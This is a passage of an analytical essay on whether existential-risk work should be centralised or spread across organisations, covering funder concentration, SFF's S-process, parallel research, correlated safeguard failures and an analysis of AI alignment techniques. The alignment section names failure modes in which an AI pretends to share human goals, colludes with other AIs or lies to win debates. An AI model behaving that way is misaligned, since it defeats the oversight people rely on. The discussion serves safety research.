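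A critic of the other 2023 post worried about competition. If two organisations run one programme each, a donation to one of them shows which programme the donor prefers. If each runs two, the donor could rank the four programmes in 24 ways, and by the critic's count 20 of these are compatible with a gift to the first organisation. That organisation therefore learns little about which programme to improve. This applies to small donors, who rarely explain their gifts, but a large funder can tell an organisation what it thinks or restrict the grant to one programme.

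### How many people want a single actor

Gooen rejects complete centralisation and wants gradual changes, such as more mergers and "labs divisions" where new teams can experiment before they leave. He thinks a separate organisation makes particular sense when it has to evaluate senior people or other organisations, or when it would create a severe legal risk for a parent body. But he thinks organisations with more than 300 people should be feasible. When Jason raised the danger of concentrating power, Gooen suggested that a much larger group could regularly vote on the small group in charge.

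The other writer would prefer twenty organisations of about 50 people each to three of that size with everyone else working alone, and thought that one organisation of 1,000 would probably be the worst option. Nobody in the two discussions asked for a single body to run everything. The Australian manager came closest, since he wanted funders to pool their money for Australia in one or a few organisations. Both discussions involved small groups of volunteers, so this is weak evidence about the whole field, and some people do argue for a single project to build advanced AI.

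It is hard to identify which organisations should merge, even on a modest scale. Angelina Li spent ten minutes looking through a list of organisations in the movement for some that should combine, and found fewer good candidates than she expected. Regional groups and policy organisations often had good reasons to stay separate, and some organisations with similar aims disagreed about how to achieve them. Rohin Shah pointed out that her list left out most of the small AI safety groups. Gooen thought that many could at least partly merge, but didn't want to upset people by naming them.

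He also asked whether two organisations with the same funder are very different from two projects in one organisation. A 2023 survey of 41 people invited to a meeting of the movement's leading figures gives some reason to doubt that they are. Asked how far their organisation's priorities ended up deferring to Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, respondents gave an average answer of 4.4 on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 7 (totally).

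## Positions between the two

If organisations with the same funder already defer to it, merging them or splitting them up may change less than it seems to. It helps to ask separately who provides the money, who judges the projects, who sets common rules and who does the work, because the answers can differ. The Manhattan Project and Operation Warp Speed, for instance, combined central funding with several competing technical approaches.

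### Which functions to centralise

In 2023 a philosopher who helped found effective altruism divided centralisation into five parts. Decision-making power is how far a small group determines what the whole movement does. Ownership is whether anyone legally controls the movement's name or ideas, and membership is how hard it is to join or leave. Information flow is whether information travels only downwards from the decision-makers, or also upwards and sideways. Culture is whether people feel free to act on their own judgement or think they ought to defer. He considered the movement very decentralised in ownership, fairly decentralised in membership and information flow, and somewhere in the middle on decision-making power and culture.

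He thought this gave it the disadvantages of both, because many people treated it as a single body although nobody could coordinate it like one. Members made this mistake too, so someone who noticed a gap might assume that a central organisation was dealing with it or had a good reason not to, when often nobody had tried.

Some of his reasons for centralising concerned problems that affect everyone, such as members whose misconduct harms the whole movement, or dangerous biological information that has to stay secret. Charities also lack the prices from which companies learn what people need, so the usual arguments for competition apply less well to them. A centralised movement can probably decentralise later more easily than a decentralised one can centralise, so centralising keeps both options open. He gave most weight to this last reason and to misconduct.

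But he worried that further centralisation would make the founders' mistakes permanent and that organisations without competitors would perform worse. Above all, he doubted that it would work, because a central body could not tax anyone, and people who disagreed with its plan could ignore it and still call their work effective altruism.

His main argument for centralising and his main argument against it both rest on the belief that centralising is hard. If he is right, people should think carefully before breaking up a useful central body, but shouldn't expect much from trying to create one. Effective Ventures, which housed most movement-building work when he wrote, has since broken up, so the option of keeping an existing central body has largely gone.

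Overall he leaned towards decentralisation, with more shared services that people could use or ignore. His model was academic philosophy, which has a common encyclopedia, journals that certify good work, and a job board that two philosophers set up. As he remembered it, the American Philosophical Association used to advertise jobs itself but now uses their board because it is better. For effective altruism he suggested a quarterly journal, a training programme for future leaders, and a team to watch for serious risks to the movement.

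Shared services reduce duplication without giving anyone authority over the rest, so the team that monitors risks could warn people about a reckless project but could not end it. That may be acceptable when the danger is reputational damage, but much less so when it is a pathogen.

A critic replied that effective altruism was already highly centralised, whatever its legal form. One funder supplied 70% of the money, a second organisation controlled the central institutions, and all 17 senior figures the philosopher had listed worked, or had worked, for one of the two. On an informal scale where 10 means that one person has all the power, the critic gave effective altruism an 8 and the environmental and feminist movements a 2 or 3. In response to the comparison with philosophy, he said that people would call philosophy very centralised if the American Philosophical Association controlled 70%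 of its grants and had unelected leaders.

The 70% referred only to money for building the movement, although Coefficient's share of AI safety philanthropy in 2025 was about the same. Another reader objected that the organisations made their own plans despite the concentrated funding, and that the funder did not threaten to withdraw grants to get its way. The reader added that it had even funded rivals to established groups, including a careers service whose founders thought 80,000 Hours was lacking in important ways.

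These are signs of real independence. But a funder can influence grantees without threatening them if they try to guess what it wants, and the survey of leading figures suggests that some do. The critic seems right about who could make the decisions, while the other reader seems right about who usually makes them.

Voting would change who makes decisions without changing where the money comes from. Members of the movement's Norwegian branch elect its board at a yearly assembly, and the board sets the strategy. But around 2018 to 2021, members' fees covered little more than the assembly. Most of the budget came from a central organisation that depended on Open Philanthropy, so members who voted for something their funder disliked might have had no way to pay for it. Voting is also slow, which one of its supporters called his biggest worry.

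### Many centres under shared rules

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, spent much of her career studying arrangements of this kind. She called them polycentric, meaning that many formally independent centres make decisions but take account of each other and follow some shared rules. In the 1970s she and her colleagues compared police departments in American cities. Small and medium-sized departments generally did at least as well as large ones at patrolling and answering calls, while crime laboratories and radio communications benefited from larger scale.

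Ostrom later studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that communities had managed for generations without exhausting them. She found eight features that the lasting systems tended to share:

1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions.
3. Most people who have to follow the rules can help to change them.
4. Monitors check the resource and its users, and answer to the users.
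5. Penalties start small and grow with repeated offences.
6. People can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. Outside authorities accept the users' right to organise.
8. In larger systems, local groups belong to wider ones that deal with wider problems.

Applying the idea to climate change, she argued that people should not simply wait for a global treaty. Cities, states, companies and households could reduce emissions immediately, often with local benefits such as cleaner air and lower fuel bills, and could learn from each other's attempts. She thought people were more likely to cooperate when they accept joint responsibility, get frequent and reliable information, communicate with each other, and know who else has promised to act and that someone is checking whether they do. She still wanted global agreements, but doubted they would work well without efforts at other levels.

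She also described the drawbacks of this approach. Factories may move to places with weaker rules, policies may conflict, companies may sell certificates for reductions that never happened, and some people will let others do the work.

Ostrom's findings carry over only partly to existential risk. A city that cuts its emissions helps even if its neighbour does nothing, but containing a dangerous pathogen requires every laboratory to succeed. The communities she studied could also see when fish stocks fell and correct their rules, whereas the first clear sign of failure with an existential risk may come too late. Polycentric arrangements therefore look better suited to research and preparation than to controlling the most dangerous materials, unless the shared rules include inspections and penalties that every laboratory has to accept.

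### Who holds the money and who judges

Providing money for grants and choosing the projects can easily be done by different people, and the debate about centralised grantmaking is mostly about who chooses. MathiasKB (2022), in *Issues with centralised grantmaking*, was uneasy that about a dozen people, however clever and hardworking, gave away hundreds of millions of dollars. Grantmakers can't know everything, so they rely on signs such as a recommendation from someone they know or an impressive degree. These signs may be reasonable, but if all grantmakers use the same ones, they will miss the same people. MathiasKB compared grantmakers to antivirus programs. Two programs that each catch 90% of viruses will together catch 99% if their misses are unrelated, but still only 90% if they miss the same ones.

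MathiasKB wanted to add other kinds of grantmaking to the existing system without replacing it. One suggestion was regranting, in which a funder gives many individuals their own budgets to distribute. MathiasKB praised the FTX Future Fund's regranting programme, which collapsed with the rest of the fund seven months later. Many people had chosen the programme's grants, but all the money came from one source.

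A pooled fund does the reverse by having a few grantmakers allocate many donors' money. *Should you donate through funds* (suryanshm, aog and Sim, 2025), a post for Longview Philanthropy, argues that specialists have more time to investigate, can look for projects themselves and can act quickly. Pooling also spares donors from guessing what the others will support. Longview runs such funds, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the advantages are plausible. In return, donors give up their separate judgement.

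Several people defended central judgement in their replies to MathiasKB. One argued that grantmakers do much more than accept or reject proposals, because they also build fields, consult many outside experts and handle private information that would be hard to share widely. Another raised the unilateralist's curse, but added that the number of grantmakers matters less if they talk to each other.

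One proposed compromise was a central team that vetoes clearly harmful projects and leaves the choice among the rest to many people. The main weakness is that a mistaken veto is final within that system, so it would suit obviously dangerous projects better than merely unusual ones. Someone else suggested that grantmakers tell applicants when they think a project could do harm, and put them in touch with a specialist who could talk them out of it or help them make it safer. Otherwise, a rejected applicant may just find another funder.

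### How the S-process divides a budget

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), funded mainly by Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, has a single budget but lets several people judge grants separately. It uses a method called the S-process (the "S" stands for "simulation"). According to *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations*, Tallinn developed it with Andrew Critch and Oliver Habryka.

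The people who evaluate the applications are called recommenders. The steps below follow the description by the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), with some details from a recommender's account of a 2021 round:

1. The funder chooses the recommenders. In 2021 Tallinn looked for a variety of views and left part of the choice to chance.
2. For each applicant, each recommender states how valuable another dollar would be at every level of funding. In 2021 they did this with three numbers: the value of the first dollar, the amount after which more money would be useless, and the shape of the curve in between. They could also put a value on keeping the money for a later round.
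3. The recommenders meet, discuss the applications on which a discussion seems most useful, and revise their numbers.
4. The funder makes similar curves for the recommenders, stating how valuable it would be to let each of them direct another dollar. These curves divide the budget among them.
5. The algorithm gives each recommender a turn, over and over. In 2021 each turn allocated $1,000 to the applicant for whom that recommender valued it most, counting everything the applicant had already received from anyone.
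6. The funder looks at the result and decides what to pay.

In an example with invented numbers, two recommenders, Ana and Ben, each direct $200,000 and allocate $100,000 per turn. None of the three applicants can use more than $200,000.

| Applicant | Ana's value for the first $100,000 | Ana's value for the second | Ben's value for the first $100,000 | Ben's value for the second | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
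| Respirators | 10 | 3 | 8 | 2 | $100,000 |
| Detection | 7 | 4 | 5 | 3 | $100,000 |
| Public campaign | 0 | 0 | 9 | 6 | $200,000 |

Ana starts with respirators (10) and Ben with the campaign (9). Respirators now have their first $100,000, and another grant there is worth only 3 to Ana, so she chooses detection (7) next. Ben's best remaining choice is the second $100,000 for the campaign (6).

If Ana and Ben were separate funders who never spoke, Ben would have chosen the campaign and respirators, because he wouldn't have known that Ana was already paying for respirators. The respirator project would have received $200,000, although neither of them values the second $100,000 highly. The S-process avoids this without requiring them to agree about the campaign. Ben also can't gain influence by multiplying all his numbers by ten, because only his own ranking guides his share of the money.

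He or Ana could still gain by being dishonest more selectively. Suppose Ana pretends that respirators are worthless. She then gives both her grants to detection, while Ben pays for the campaign and then for respirators. By her true values, the total rises from 17 to 21. The 2021 recommender noticed many such opportunities but believed that everyone had tried to be honest. The process depends partly on this goodwill and on the risk that a recommender who behaves badly will get less money to direct and no further invitation.

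Applicants had an incentive to exaggerate too. In 2021 the default curve showed the value of each additional dollar falling in a straight line, reaching zero at the amount beyond which more money was useless. After the first $100,000, the value of another dollar had fallen by half for an applicant who could use $200,000, but by only 10% for one who could use $1 million. An applicant with a believable plan to spend more therefore looked better at every stage.

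### What the S-process gives up

The algorithm in the example would produce the same result if Ana thought the campaign was harmful rather than just useless. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) says the process generally favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about. This helps unusual ideas but gives up most of the protection that a majority vote or a veto would provide.

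The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) shows how often this matters. That year there were three groups of recommenders, one general, one concerned with fairness and one with freedom. Only 23 of the 80 grants listed drew on the budgets of more than one group. The other groups may have liked the remaining 57 too, since a recommender has less reason to fund something that somebody else has already funded. But the Charter Cities Institute received $119,000, all from the freedom group, although more than one recommender publicly disowned the grant.

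The 2021 recommender suggested letting people enter negative numbers for harmful projects and showing those numbers clearly to the others. In the example, if Ana valued each $100,000 for the campaign at −10 and the algorithm averaged her numbers with Ben's, the campaign would get nothing. Since 2024 the fund has included a simulated recommender that uses an average of everyone's curves. It directed about 10% of the money in 2025, so it can add to grants with broad support but can't block anything. It gave $108,000 to Ovelle Bio, though at least two recommenders disowned the company's grant.

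The recommenders' independence also has limits, because the funder decides how much money each of them directs. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected the fairness and freedom groups to direct $2 million to $4 million each in 2025, but the freedom group ended up with $14 million and the fairness group with $1.8 million. The funder can also ignore the result. In 2023 Tallinn gave $1 million to a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology before the process had finished, and the process later produced a recommendation of $223,000.

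Investigation is also less thorough. In 2021 the recommenders had other jobs, and they recommended some grants of hundreds of thousands of dollars or more after very little research. They often relied on their existing impressions of people and organisations. Most of the money went to groups that openly identified with effective altruism, although the fund had no formal connection with the movement. Having recommenders judge separately had not removed the shared background that worried MathiasKB.

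The same recommender thought that anyone directing the whole $9.6 million alone would have returned a substantial part of it, yet together the recommenders spent nearly all of it. Perhaps each found good projects that the others had missed. But a process that follows the most enthusiastic person will also fund more projects that somebody has overrated, and we cannot tell from the amount spent which effect was larger.

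The fund has tried to make its grantees less dependent on Tallinn. In 2025 about 28% of the recommended money took the form of matching pledges, which an organisation receives only if it raises money elsewhere. The Centre for the Governance of AI, for example, could claim 25 cents for each outside dollar, so it needed almost $2.8 million from other donors to collect its full pledge of $696,000. This encourages organisations to find more supporters, but it also makes their funding less certain and means they spend more time on fundraising.

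The fund also shares its recommenders' judgements with other donors, which resembles the voluntary services the philosopher wanted. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists how the algorithm would have allocated another $5 million or $15 million. METR would have received a further $220,000 in the first case and $1.21 million in the second. Donors who follow the list save a lot of work, but as more of them do so, more of their money depends on the judgement of the same twelve people.

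The Survival and Flourishing Fund planned a main round of $14 million to $28 million for 2026, with Tallinn as the only funder. Moskovitz's contribution later helped raise the total well above that range. The process can evidently add a second large funder without giving up separate judgements, though Moskovitz was not new to the field.

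## How much another approach adds

The Survival and Flourishing Fund often supports projects that only one recommender is excited about. That makes sense if an extra approach can add something even when most people doubt it. How much it adds depends on its chance of success and on whether it would work when the others fail.

Suppose n approaches each succeed independently with probability p, and any one success would prevent a catastrophe. The chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 20%, that chance is 20% with one approach, 36% with two, 59% with four and 89% with ten. The second approach adds 16 percentage points, but the tenth adds less than 3.

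On a fixed budget, a second approach takes money from the first, which is easy to overlook when using this formula. Suppose the whole budget buys one approach a 20% chance of success. If half the money buys half the chance, two approaches at 10% each give a 19% chance that at least one succeeds. This is slightly lower than 20% because sometimes both succeed, and the second success adds nothing. Splitting the money helps only if each half buys a chance of more than about 10.6%. If each half buys 14%, for instance, the combined chance is 26%.

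### Why an investor's reason is not enough

Investors hold shares in many companies so that one failure can't ruin them. Some accept a lower average return for this safety, because losing half their savings would hurt more than an equal gain would help. In an essay on charitable giving, Tomasik (2013) argued that altruists have much less reason to think this way, because sparing ten animals from suffering is ten times as good as sparing one, even if the donor doesn't feel ten times as pleased. He thought donors to large charities should pick the one that does the most good per dollar on average.

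The same reasoning applies to the chance of survival. Suppose one plan is certain to lower the risk of extinction by 1 percentage point, while another has a 10% chance of lowering it by 12 points and otherwise does nothing. Humanity is more likely to survive under the second plan, because it lowers the risk by 1.2 points on average, though a cautious investor might prefer the first.

A small donor usually shouldn't split a donation, even when one success is enough. For example, two approaches might each have a 50% chance of success, and a donation might raise the first to 50.10% or the second to 50.06%. The chance that at least one succeeds starts at 75%. It rises to 75.05% if the whole donation goes to the first approach, 75.03% if it goes to the second, and 75.04% if the donor splits it equally. The donation is too small to change how much good the next dollar does, so whichever approach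 is best for the first dollar is best for the whole donation.

A large funder's giving changes how much good the next dollar does. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, divided its money among several worldviews, or sets of beliefs about which causes matter most. It accepted that a funder willing to risk doing no good had a case for backing only its best guess. It still spread its money, partly because it had enough to transform several causes, and the returns would diminish rapidly if it gave everything to one.

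Tomasik made a similar exception for new charities, whose first dollars and employees can matter far more than later ones. He also imagined two altruists choosing start-ups to join, each with a 3% chance of earning them $10 million to give away. If money beyond $10 million is worth much less, they should join different start-ups, which raises the chance that at least one succeeds from 3% to 5.9%. This assumes that a second person would hardly improve the first start-up's chances, though Tomasik allowed for pairs who work exceptionally well together. The formula's assumption that one success is enough is an extreme case of diminishing returns, since a second success is then worth nothing.

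We should also distrust any ranking of approaches, since the top approach often ranks first partly because someone overestimated it. It may still be the best choice for the first dollar, but its lead is probably smaller than it looks. A large funder should therefore start spreading its money across approaches sooner than it would if it took the ranking at face value.

Tomasik's other reason for spreading money was to find out which charities work best by trying many new ones. This can justify funding an approach that currently looks second-best, if the funder can act on what it learns.

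### Starting several and dropping the weaker ones

Richard Nelson, an economist at the RAND Corporation, which studied research policy for the US Air Force, worked out what this kind of learning could be worth. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) sets out an example from his 1961 article.

The Air Force wants a new fighter but doesn't know which design will turn out well. Building and flying a prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. Each design has a 40% chance of being good. Finishing a good design costs another $50 million and takes another 20 months, while finishing a bad one costs another $100 million and takes another 50 months. If the Air Force builds several prototypes at once, it finishes a good one, if there is one, and drops the rest.

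With one prototype, the expected cost in millions of dollars is 10 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 100 = 90. With two, the chance that both designs are poor is 36%, so the expected cost is 20 + 0.64 × 50 + 0.36 × 100 = 88. The second prototype therefore lowers the expected cost by $2 million and also saves about seven months. The last column below adds $1 million for each month, the price Nelson put on delay.

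| Plan | Expected cost | Expected time | Cost including delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | $148.0 million |
| Two at once | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | $138.8 million |
| Three at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $137.3 million |
| Four at once | $96.5 million | 43.9 months | $140.4 million |
| Up to three, one after another | $80.4 million | 65.7 months | $146.1 million |

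The last row comes from Scherer, who objected that Nelson had ignored the option of trying designs in turn. This is the cheapest plan before counting delay, but it is also the slowest, so it remains the cheapest only if a month's delay costs less than about $510,000. In existential risk, the harm from delay depends on how soon the danger might arrive. A group that expects dangerous AI within five years can't try three approaches in turn if each takes three years to test.

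Many good plans combine parallel and sequential trials. In one of Scherer's calculations, each project has a 5% chance of success, and the planner wants a 95% chance of at least one success within six periods. The cheapest schedule runs 6 projects in the first period, then 7, 8, 10, 12 and 17 in the following periods, stopping after the first success. In another calculation, spreading the trials over two periods instead of one raised profits substantially, but a third or fourth period added little.

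Scherer also found that it is worth running more projects in parallel when success is more valuable or each project is less likely to work. Both seem true of much existential-risk work, but this doesn't justify funding every project with a small chance of success. When each project had a 1% chance of success and cost $1,000, no schedule he tried was profitable if success brought in $7,500 a year or less.

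According to *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959), parallel work makes most sense when the Air Force wants a large technical advance, nobody knows which design is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. RAND's longer summary of the paper adds that early work must be able to reduce the uncertainty substantially.

This last condition is often hard to meet in work on existential risk. Researchers can measure how well a respirator filters particles, but they can test a method for controlling superhuman AI only on weaker systems. If those systems are a poor guide, a funder that drops the methods that look least promising early on may drop the one that would have worked. *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects* (Abernathy and Rosenbloom, 1969) treats keeping options open as a benefit in its own right, which can be a reason to continue several methods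 even when early tests reveal little.

Someone might still prefer to concentrate on one approach if they can't support several properly. Ellerman (2003), in *Parallel Experimentation and Evolutionary Analogies*, points out that the advice not to put all your eggs in one basket assumes that a basket is equally safe however closely you watch it. If you can watch only one basket properly, it may be safest to put all the eggs there. Likewise, if an approach has no chance with less than $80 million, a budget of $100 million can't support two such approaches. But Ellerman favours parallel work when people don't know enough to pick the best approach.

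He also borrows an idea from the biologist Sewall Wright, who noticed that breeders divide a herd into small groups and crossbreed them when one group produces a clearly superior animal. Groups that mix constantly lose their differences, but completely isolated groups can't benefit from each other's improvements. If the analogy holds for research, several teams should work apart for a while and then share what they find, which is harder to arrange when they meet every day.

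Nelson concluded that people should be slow to condemn independent and competing efforts as wasteful. But in his example, one buyer pays for every prototype and decides which to finish, so the example supports trying several approaches, though not necessarily having several organisations do the work.

### One organisation or two

A small model with invented numbers separates the two questions. There are 2 units of effort in total and two approaches, and success with either is enough. Each approach has a 50% chance of being workable. A workable approach given x units of effort succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−x), so 1 unit gives a 63% chance of success and 2 units give 86%. Effort on an unworkable approach achieves nothing. Setting up each organisation takes 0.2 units.

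Two organisations with one approach each have 0.8 units left to spend on it. A workable approach then succeeds 55% of the time, so each organisation has about a 28% chance of success overall. Both fail about 53% of the time, which leaves a 47% chance that at least one succeeds.

One organisation that runs both approaches pays a single set-up cost and can spend 0.9 units on each. If one approach's workability is independent of the other's, the chance of at least one success is 0.51. If the organisation's leaders have a blind spot that makes either both approaches workable or neither, the chance falls to 0.42. The second approach then adds nothing, because the organisation would have the same chance if it put all 1.8 units into one approach.

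| Set-up cost per organisation | Two organisations, one approach each | One organisation, independent approaches | One organisation, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.39 |

At the lower set-up effort, the better arrangement depends on how likely the blind spot is. If two organisations would certainly avoid it, they do better when a single organisation has more than about a 35% chance of having it. If the two would share it half the time, that threshold rises to about 78%. A single organisation that certainly has the blind spot does as well as two when the set-up effort is about 0.4 per organisation, a fifth of all the effort, and does better at 0.5.

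The model also gives a rough idea of how many approaches to run. With independent approaches and a set-up cost of 0.2, the results are:

| Number of approaches | One organisation runs them all | One organisation for each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.43 |

In this calculation, several approaches do better than one, but dividing them among separate organisations helps only if separation reduces correlation enough to make up for the extra set-up work. Four separate organisations do barely better than one organisation with one approach, because setting up takes 40% of their effort.

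These results favour the single organisation by assuming that it can add an approach for free. If a new division costs as much to start as a new organisation, the single organisation's chance of success with two independent approaches is also 0.47, and even a small chance of a blind spot makes separation better. But the model also favours the separate organisations by assuming that they pick different approaches, which they may not do. If both pick the same one, their chance of success is only 0.40.

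### When approaches fail together

Correlation between failures matters most when people rely on several safeguards to make a catastrophe extremely unlikely. Suppose there are ten safeguards, each of which fails one time in ten, and a catastrophe happens only if all ten fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of catastrophe is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If the safeguards always fail together, the chance is still one in ten, as Dung and Mai (2025) point out in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*.

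Even a small correlation between safeguards' failures greatly increases the risk of catastrophe. Suppose one common cause defeats all ten safeguards 1% of the time, and their other failures are independent. Each safeguard still fails 10% of the time overall, but the chance of catastrophe is now about 1%, a hundred million times higher than if all failures were independent. Two safeguards would leave a risk of 1.8% and three a risk of 1.07%, so the other seven reduce the risk very little. Halving the chance of the common cause while keeping only three safeguards would reduce the risk to about 0.6%.

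Failures can also be correlated because nobody knows how hard the problem is. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a problem is easy, in which case each approach works 90% of the time, and a 50% chance that it is hard, in which case each works 10% of the time. Each approach then has a 50% chance of working overall. If ten approaches were independent, they would all fail about one time in a thousand, but here they all fail 17% of the time, nearly always because the problem is hard. Dividing the work among separate organisations can't remove this correlation, since they all face the same problem.

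In an old software experiment, Knight and Leveson tested programs that people had written independently to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, as *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts. People with similar training had made similar mistakes on the same difficult parts of the task.

Programs written by AI show the same pattern. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs from five coding agents, which used 23 models in total, and again found many shared failures. Nogueira and colleagues tested twelve models on 224 problems and found that combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently. A majority vote needs three of the five programs to be right, so it differs from a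 case where one success is enough. But these experiments give reason not to assume that separately written programs fail independently.

### Seven techniques for aligning AI

Dung and Mai applied this reasoning to AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems behave as people intend. They judged which of seven conditions, which they call failure modes, might defeat each of seven alignment techniques. They counted a failure mode against a technique if it creates a non-negligible chance that the technique fails to provide safety. The last column gives the totals from their table.

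| Technique | How it should work | Conditions that may defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training favours the answers they prefer | 5 |
| AI feedback | Another AI rates the answers according to written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger AI, which learns to outperform it | 6 |
| Debate | Two AIs argue in front of a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
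| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty | 2 |
| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts, but does not pursue goals | 1, and 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person divides hard tasks among weaker AIs, then uses the results to train a stronger one | 2 |

The most widely shared condition is that an AI behaves well in training but generalises dangerously to new situations, which may defeat six of the seven techniques. Four more conditions may each defeat four:

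- AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps.
- An AI learns early in training to pretend that it shares human goals.
- Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more widely.
- Checking an answer is not much easier than producing it.

Collusion between AIs may defeat three techniques. Two may fail because they cost too much or reduce performance, so developers choose something less safe.

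This suggests that human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation together provide much less protection than three independent techniques would. They are cheap and fit the way companies already train models, but the same five conditions may defeat all three. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better, because dangerous generalisation is the only condition in the table that may defeat both. However, nobody has shown that the two work together in a leading model.

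The totals need some care because the table doesn't always match the explanation. In the table, neither deception nor collusion is a failure mode for iterated amplification, but Dung and Mai write that AIs working on separate parts of a task may be prone to both. They also omit iterated amplification when they list the techniques that early deception would not defeat. Counting both conditions raises its total from two to four, which matters because they recommend it partly for having few failure modes. Similarly, the table marks extreme capability as unclear for Scientist AI, but they call it a failure mode in the explanation.

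Dung and Mai's choice of conditions also makes shared causes of failure look more common. They deliberately looked for general conditions that might affect many techniques, and left out weaknesses specific to one, such as the possibility that an AI can win debates more easily by lying. Three of their seven techniques are closely related. They also left out monitoring, safety evaluations and most of governance, which they expect to fail in different ways. Techniques that share a condition may still rarely fail together, since the condition may be unlikely or may defeat one technique much more often than another. They describe the analysis as exploratory and very uncertain, which seems right.

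Their practical advice, which doesn't depend on every entry, is that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in different circumstances from the rest to a more reliable one that fails in the same circumstances. Suppose an existing technique fails 10% of the time. A second fails 5% of the time, but only when the first does too, so there is a 5% chance that both fail. Replacing the second with one that fails 30% of the time, independently of the first, would reduce that chance to 3%.

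An organisation that studies all the techniques can follow this advice more easily than one that studies only its own. But whoever compares the techniques has to imagine how they might fail, and may miss a condition under which they would all fail. Dung and Mai also expect organisations to differ in which techniques they are able to pursue. Leading AI companies are well placed to work on debate, while publicly funded programmes may be better able to pursue Scientist AI because they don't have to worry about falling behind competitors.

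### Alternatives and layers

Once one vaccine against a virus works well, a second is worth much less, and a funder can usually drop it, as in Nelson's example. Laboratory safety and emergency food stores both reduce the risk from a pandemic, but at different stages, so success with one is rarely a reason to abandon the other.

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, divide such work into three layers. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience allows some people to survive and recover even if it does. The probability of extinction from a particular risk is p = c × g × e, where:

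- c is the probability that the risk gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe.
- g is the probability that this catastrophe then becomes global.
- e is the probability that the global catastrophe then causes extinction.

If c is 20%, g is 50% and e is 10%, the probability of extinction is 1%. Halving any of the three reduces it to 0.5%, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend asking which one people can halve the most times with the available money. Comparing cuts in percentage points can be misleading, because lowering c from 20% to 15% removes a quarter of the risk, while lowering e from 10% to 5% removes half.

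This calculation doesn't require the layers to be independent, because g and e are already conditional on earlier failures. Suppose the usual response fails against 20% of all outbreaks but 50% of those that get past prevention, perhaps because someone designed them to avoid detection. The right value for g is then 50%, and using 20% would make people think they are safer than they are.

Their case for funding all three layers rests on diminishing returns, so with a small budget it may be best to strengthen only one. Some layers can also do almost nothing against particular risks. For example, there may be little anyone can do to stop a large asteroid impact from becoming a global disaster, so the money should go to deflecting asteroids beforehand and securing food for afterwards.

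Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge leaving out interactions between layers. Travel restrictions might slow a pandemic but also delay research on a treatment. Bad global governance could weaken all three layers at once, like the common cause in the example of ten safeguards. They also warn that someone who wants to kill everyone may anticipate survivors' plans, so a hostile person or AI could deliberately attack several layers.

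Within a layer, one approach may also depend on another, so a funder can't tell how much an approach adds from its success rate alone. Suppose a detection system has an 80% chance of catching an outbreak in time, and a rapid vaccine then has a 50% chance of stopping it, for a combined chance of 40%. Adding a second detection system, independent and equally reliable, would raise this to 48%, while adding a second vaccine on the same terms would raise it to 60%. Adding respirators instead would raise it to 58%, even if they had only a 30% chance of stopping the outbreak, provided they worked without detection or vaccines.

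Prevention, response and resilience may need separate organisations even if everyone agrees about what to do. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues warn against storing the plan for a power cut on computers that the power cut would disable. A body that runs all three layers from one headquarters might likewise collapse in the catastrophe its resilience work was meant for. Survivors would need shelters and food stores run by people who can keep working without that headquarters.

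## Whether independent groups spread out or duplicate each other

Separate organisations add more when they choose different approaches, but nobody makes them do so. In the earlier model comparing one organisation with two, two that picked the same approach did worse than one that ran both approaches. Whether independent groups spread out depends partly on what they gain from working on an approach that many others already pursue and on what they know about each other.

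### Two methods for one problem

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can either study X-ray photographs or guess and build models. They all agree that the X-rays are more likely to work, so they all use them. But only model-building would have worked in this case, so none of them finds the structure.

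In one version of the model, a method with n people succeeds with probability p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is the method's chance of success with unlimited staff and k measures how quickly extra people help. To keep the algebra simple, Kitcher assumes that the two methods can't both work, so their chances can be added. With N people in total, the best number to put on the better method is (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂)/2k. If this is N or more, everyone should use the better method.

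Suppose there are 20 chemists, k is 0.2, and p is 50% for X-rays and 30% for model-building.

| What the chemists do | X-rays | Model-building | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks the better method | 20 | 0 | 49% |
| A planner splits them in the best way | 11 | 9 | 70% |
| Each tries to win a prize | 14 | 6 | 68% |

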